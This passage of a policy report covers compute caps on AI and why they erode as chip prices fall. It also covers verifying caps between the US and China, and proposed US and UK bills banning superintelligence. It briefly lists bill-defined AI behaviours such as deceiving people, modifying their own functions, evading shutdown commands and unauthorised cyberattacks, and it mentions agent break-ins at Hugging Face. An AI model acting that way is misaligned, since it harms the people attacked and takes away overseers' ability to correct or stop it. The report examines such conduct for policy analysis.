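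Hardware is getting cheaper too. In March 2025, enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run at 10^20 FLOP per second cost about $500 million. If the price of the same performance falls by 30% a year, which Aguirre gives as the historical rate, it will be about $84 million after five years. A regulator can keep lowering the caps to compensate, but each cut makes them apply to smaller clusters with more owners, and eventually perhaps to single chips. By then, the regulator would no longer have the advantage of watching only a few large companies.

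The erosion matters less for agents than for superintelligence, because ordinary agents already run far below the caps. It would mainly affect a rule for cloud companies. As capable models fit on cheaper machines, more people can run them at home and avoid the hosting companies that might recognise a log.

### What the United States and China would have to verify

A national limit on computing power does not bind other countries. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They would then need an agreement with strong verification, so that neither suspected the other of building it in secret.

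To verify caps on computing power, each government would have to know how many AI chips the other had, how many of them worked together and how much computing went into each model. The largest sites are hard to hide. With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the run. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent methods of verification, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but they noted that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

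China also makes some of its own AI chips, partly in response to the export limits the United States introduced in October 2022. Western suppliers therefore could not build controls into every chip in China. The Chinese government would have to install controls in the domestic chips and let inspectors confirm that they worked.

Aguirre mentions that a licence could require several governments' signatures, so that they share control. If the US and Chinese governments both had to sign, either could respond to a breach by shutting down the other's data centres. Neither is likely to accept that, since the other could also do it in a crisis unrelated to AI. If a neutral body held a third signature and any two were enough, neither government could switch off the other's chips alone, but both would have to trust the neutral body.

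An agreement against agents would be far harder to verify than one against very large models. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could run up to 100,000 agents while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, as much as some large hospitals use. Even if inspectors found the site, they would have to read logs to learn whether people approved the software's actions, and governments are unlikely to show a rival the logs of their armies and intelligence agencies. A state that wanted the advantages of agents could therefore sign the agreement and break it at little risk.

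Even the easier kind of agreement has little support in Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna used Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to call for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

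### Two bills against superintelligence

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans on superintelligence. Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes its definition, which covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that match human performance or could easily be modified to do so.

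The first half of this definition depends on capability, not autonomy. A shopping agent of modest ability would be legal, but a predictor that surpassed people in most fields would be illegal even if it only answered questions. A sufficiently capable Scientist AI might therefore be illegal too.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would impose a temporary pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Dots and Muse could probably stay on sale with the models they already use, but their makers could not improve those models.

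The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which come closer to agency. Roll Call lists deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A strict department might find some of these characteristics in agents now on the market, given the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The department could order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That would stop a hosted agent, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

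The British bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's draft also requires precautions against improving an AI's skill at breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that builds these skills.

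The skills count only if a system can use them "independently". Under the draft's definition, a system acts independently if the people involved play a nominal part or merely carry out its instructions. A system would probably still count as independent if someone approved 500 of its actions an hour. A general restriction on agents could use this definition, because it also covers a person who copies out every answer without reading it.

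One clause in the draft does require non-agentic use, though only in AI research. It would be a crime to have AI carry out this research with "material autonomy", meaning that the system shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each major stage. An individual could face life in prison, and a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The clause addresses a serious gap, since shops and banks cannot stop such research. Proving a breach would still require the laboratory's own logs or a whistleblower, because the register of computing power would show only how many chips the laboratory used.

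Neither bill is close to becoming law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British one on September 8, and more than 70 members of both houses urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual members very rarely pass, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government also rejected a proposal in the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down data centres. Mondaq (2026) quotes the government's reply that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people elsewhere could still develop or misuse it.

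The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. HK01 reports that Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and one of the bill's sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, wants it at the top of their agenda when the new Congress meets in January. They would have to reintroduce it, and Trump, who has said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in," could veto it.

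Both bills would oblige their governments to seek an international ban on superintelligence. Burnham is pursuing something milder for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in. An agent with good logs and a working off switch might meet that standard even if it never asked for approval.
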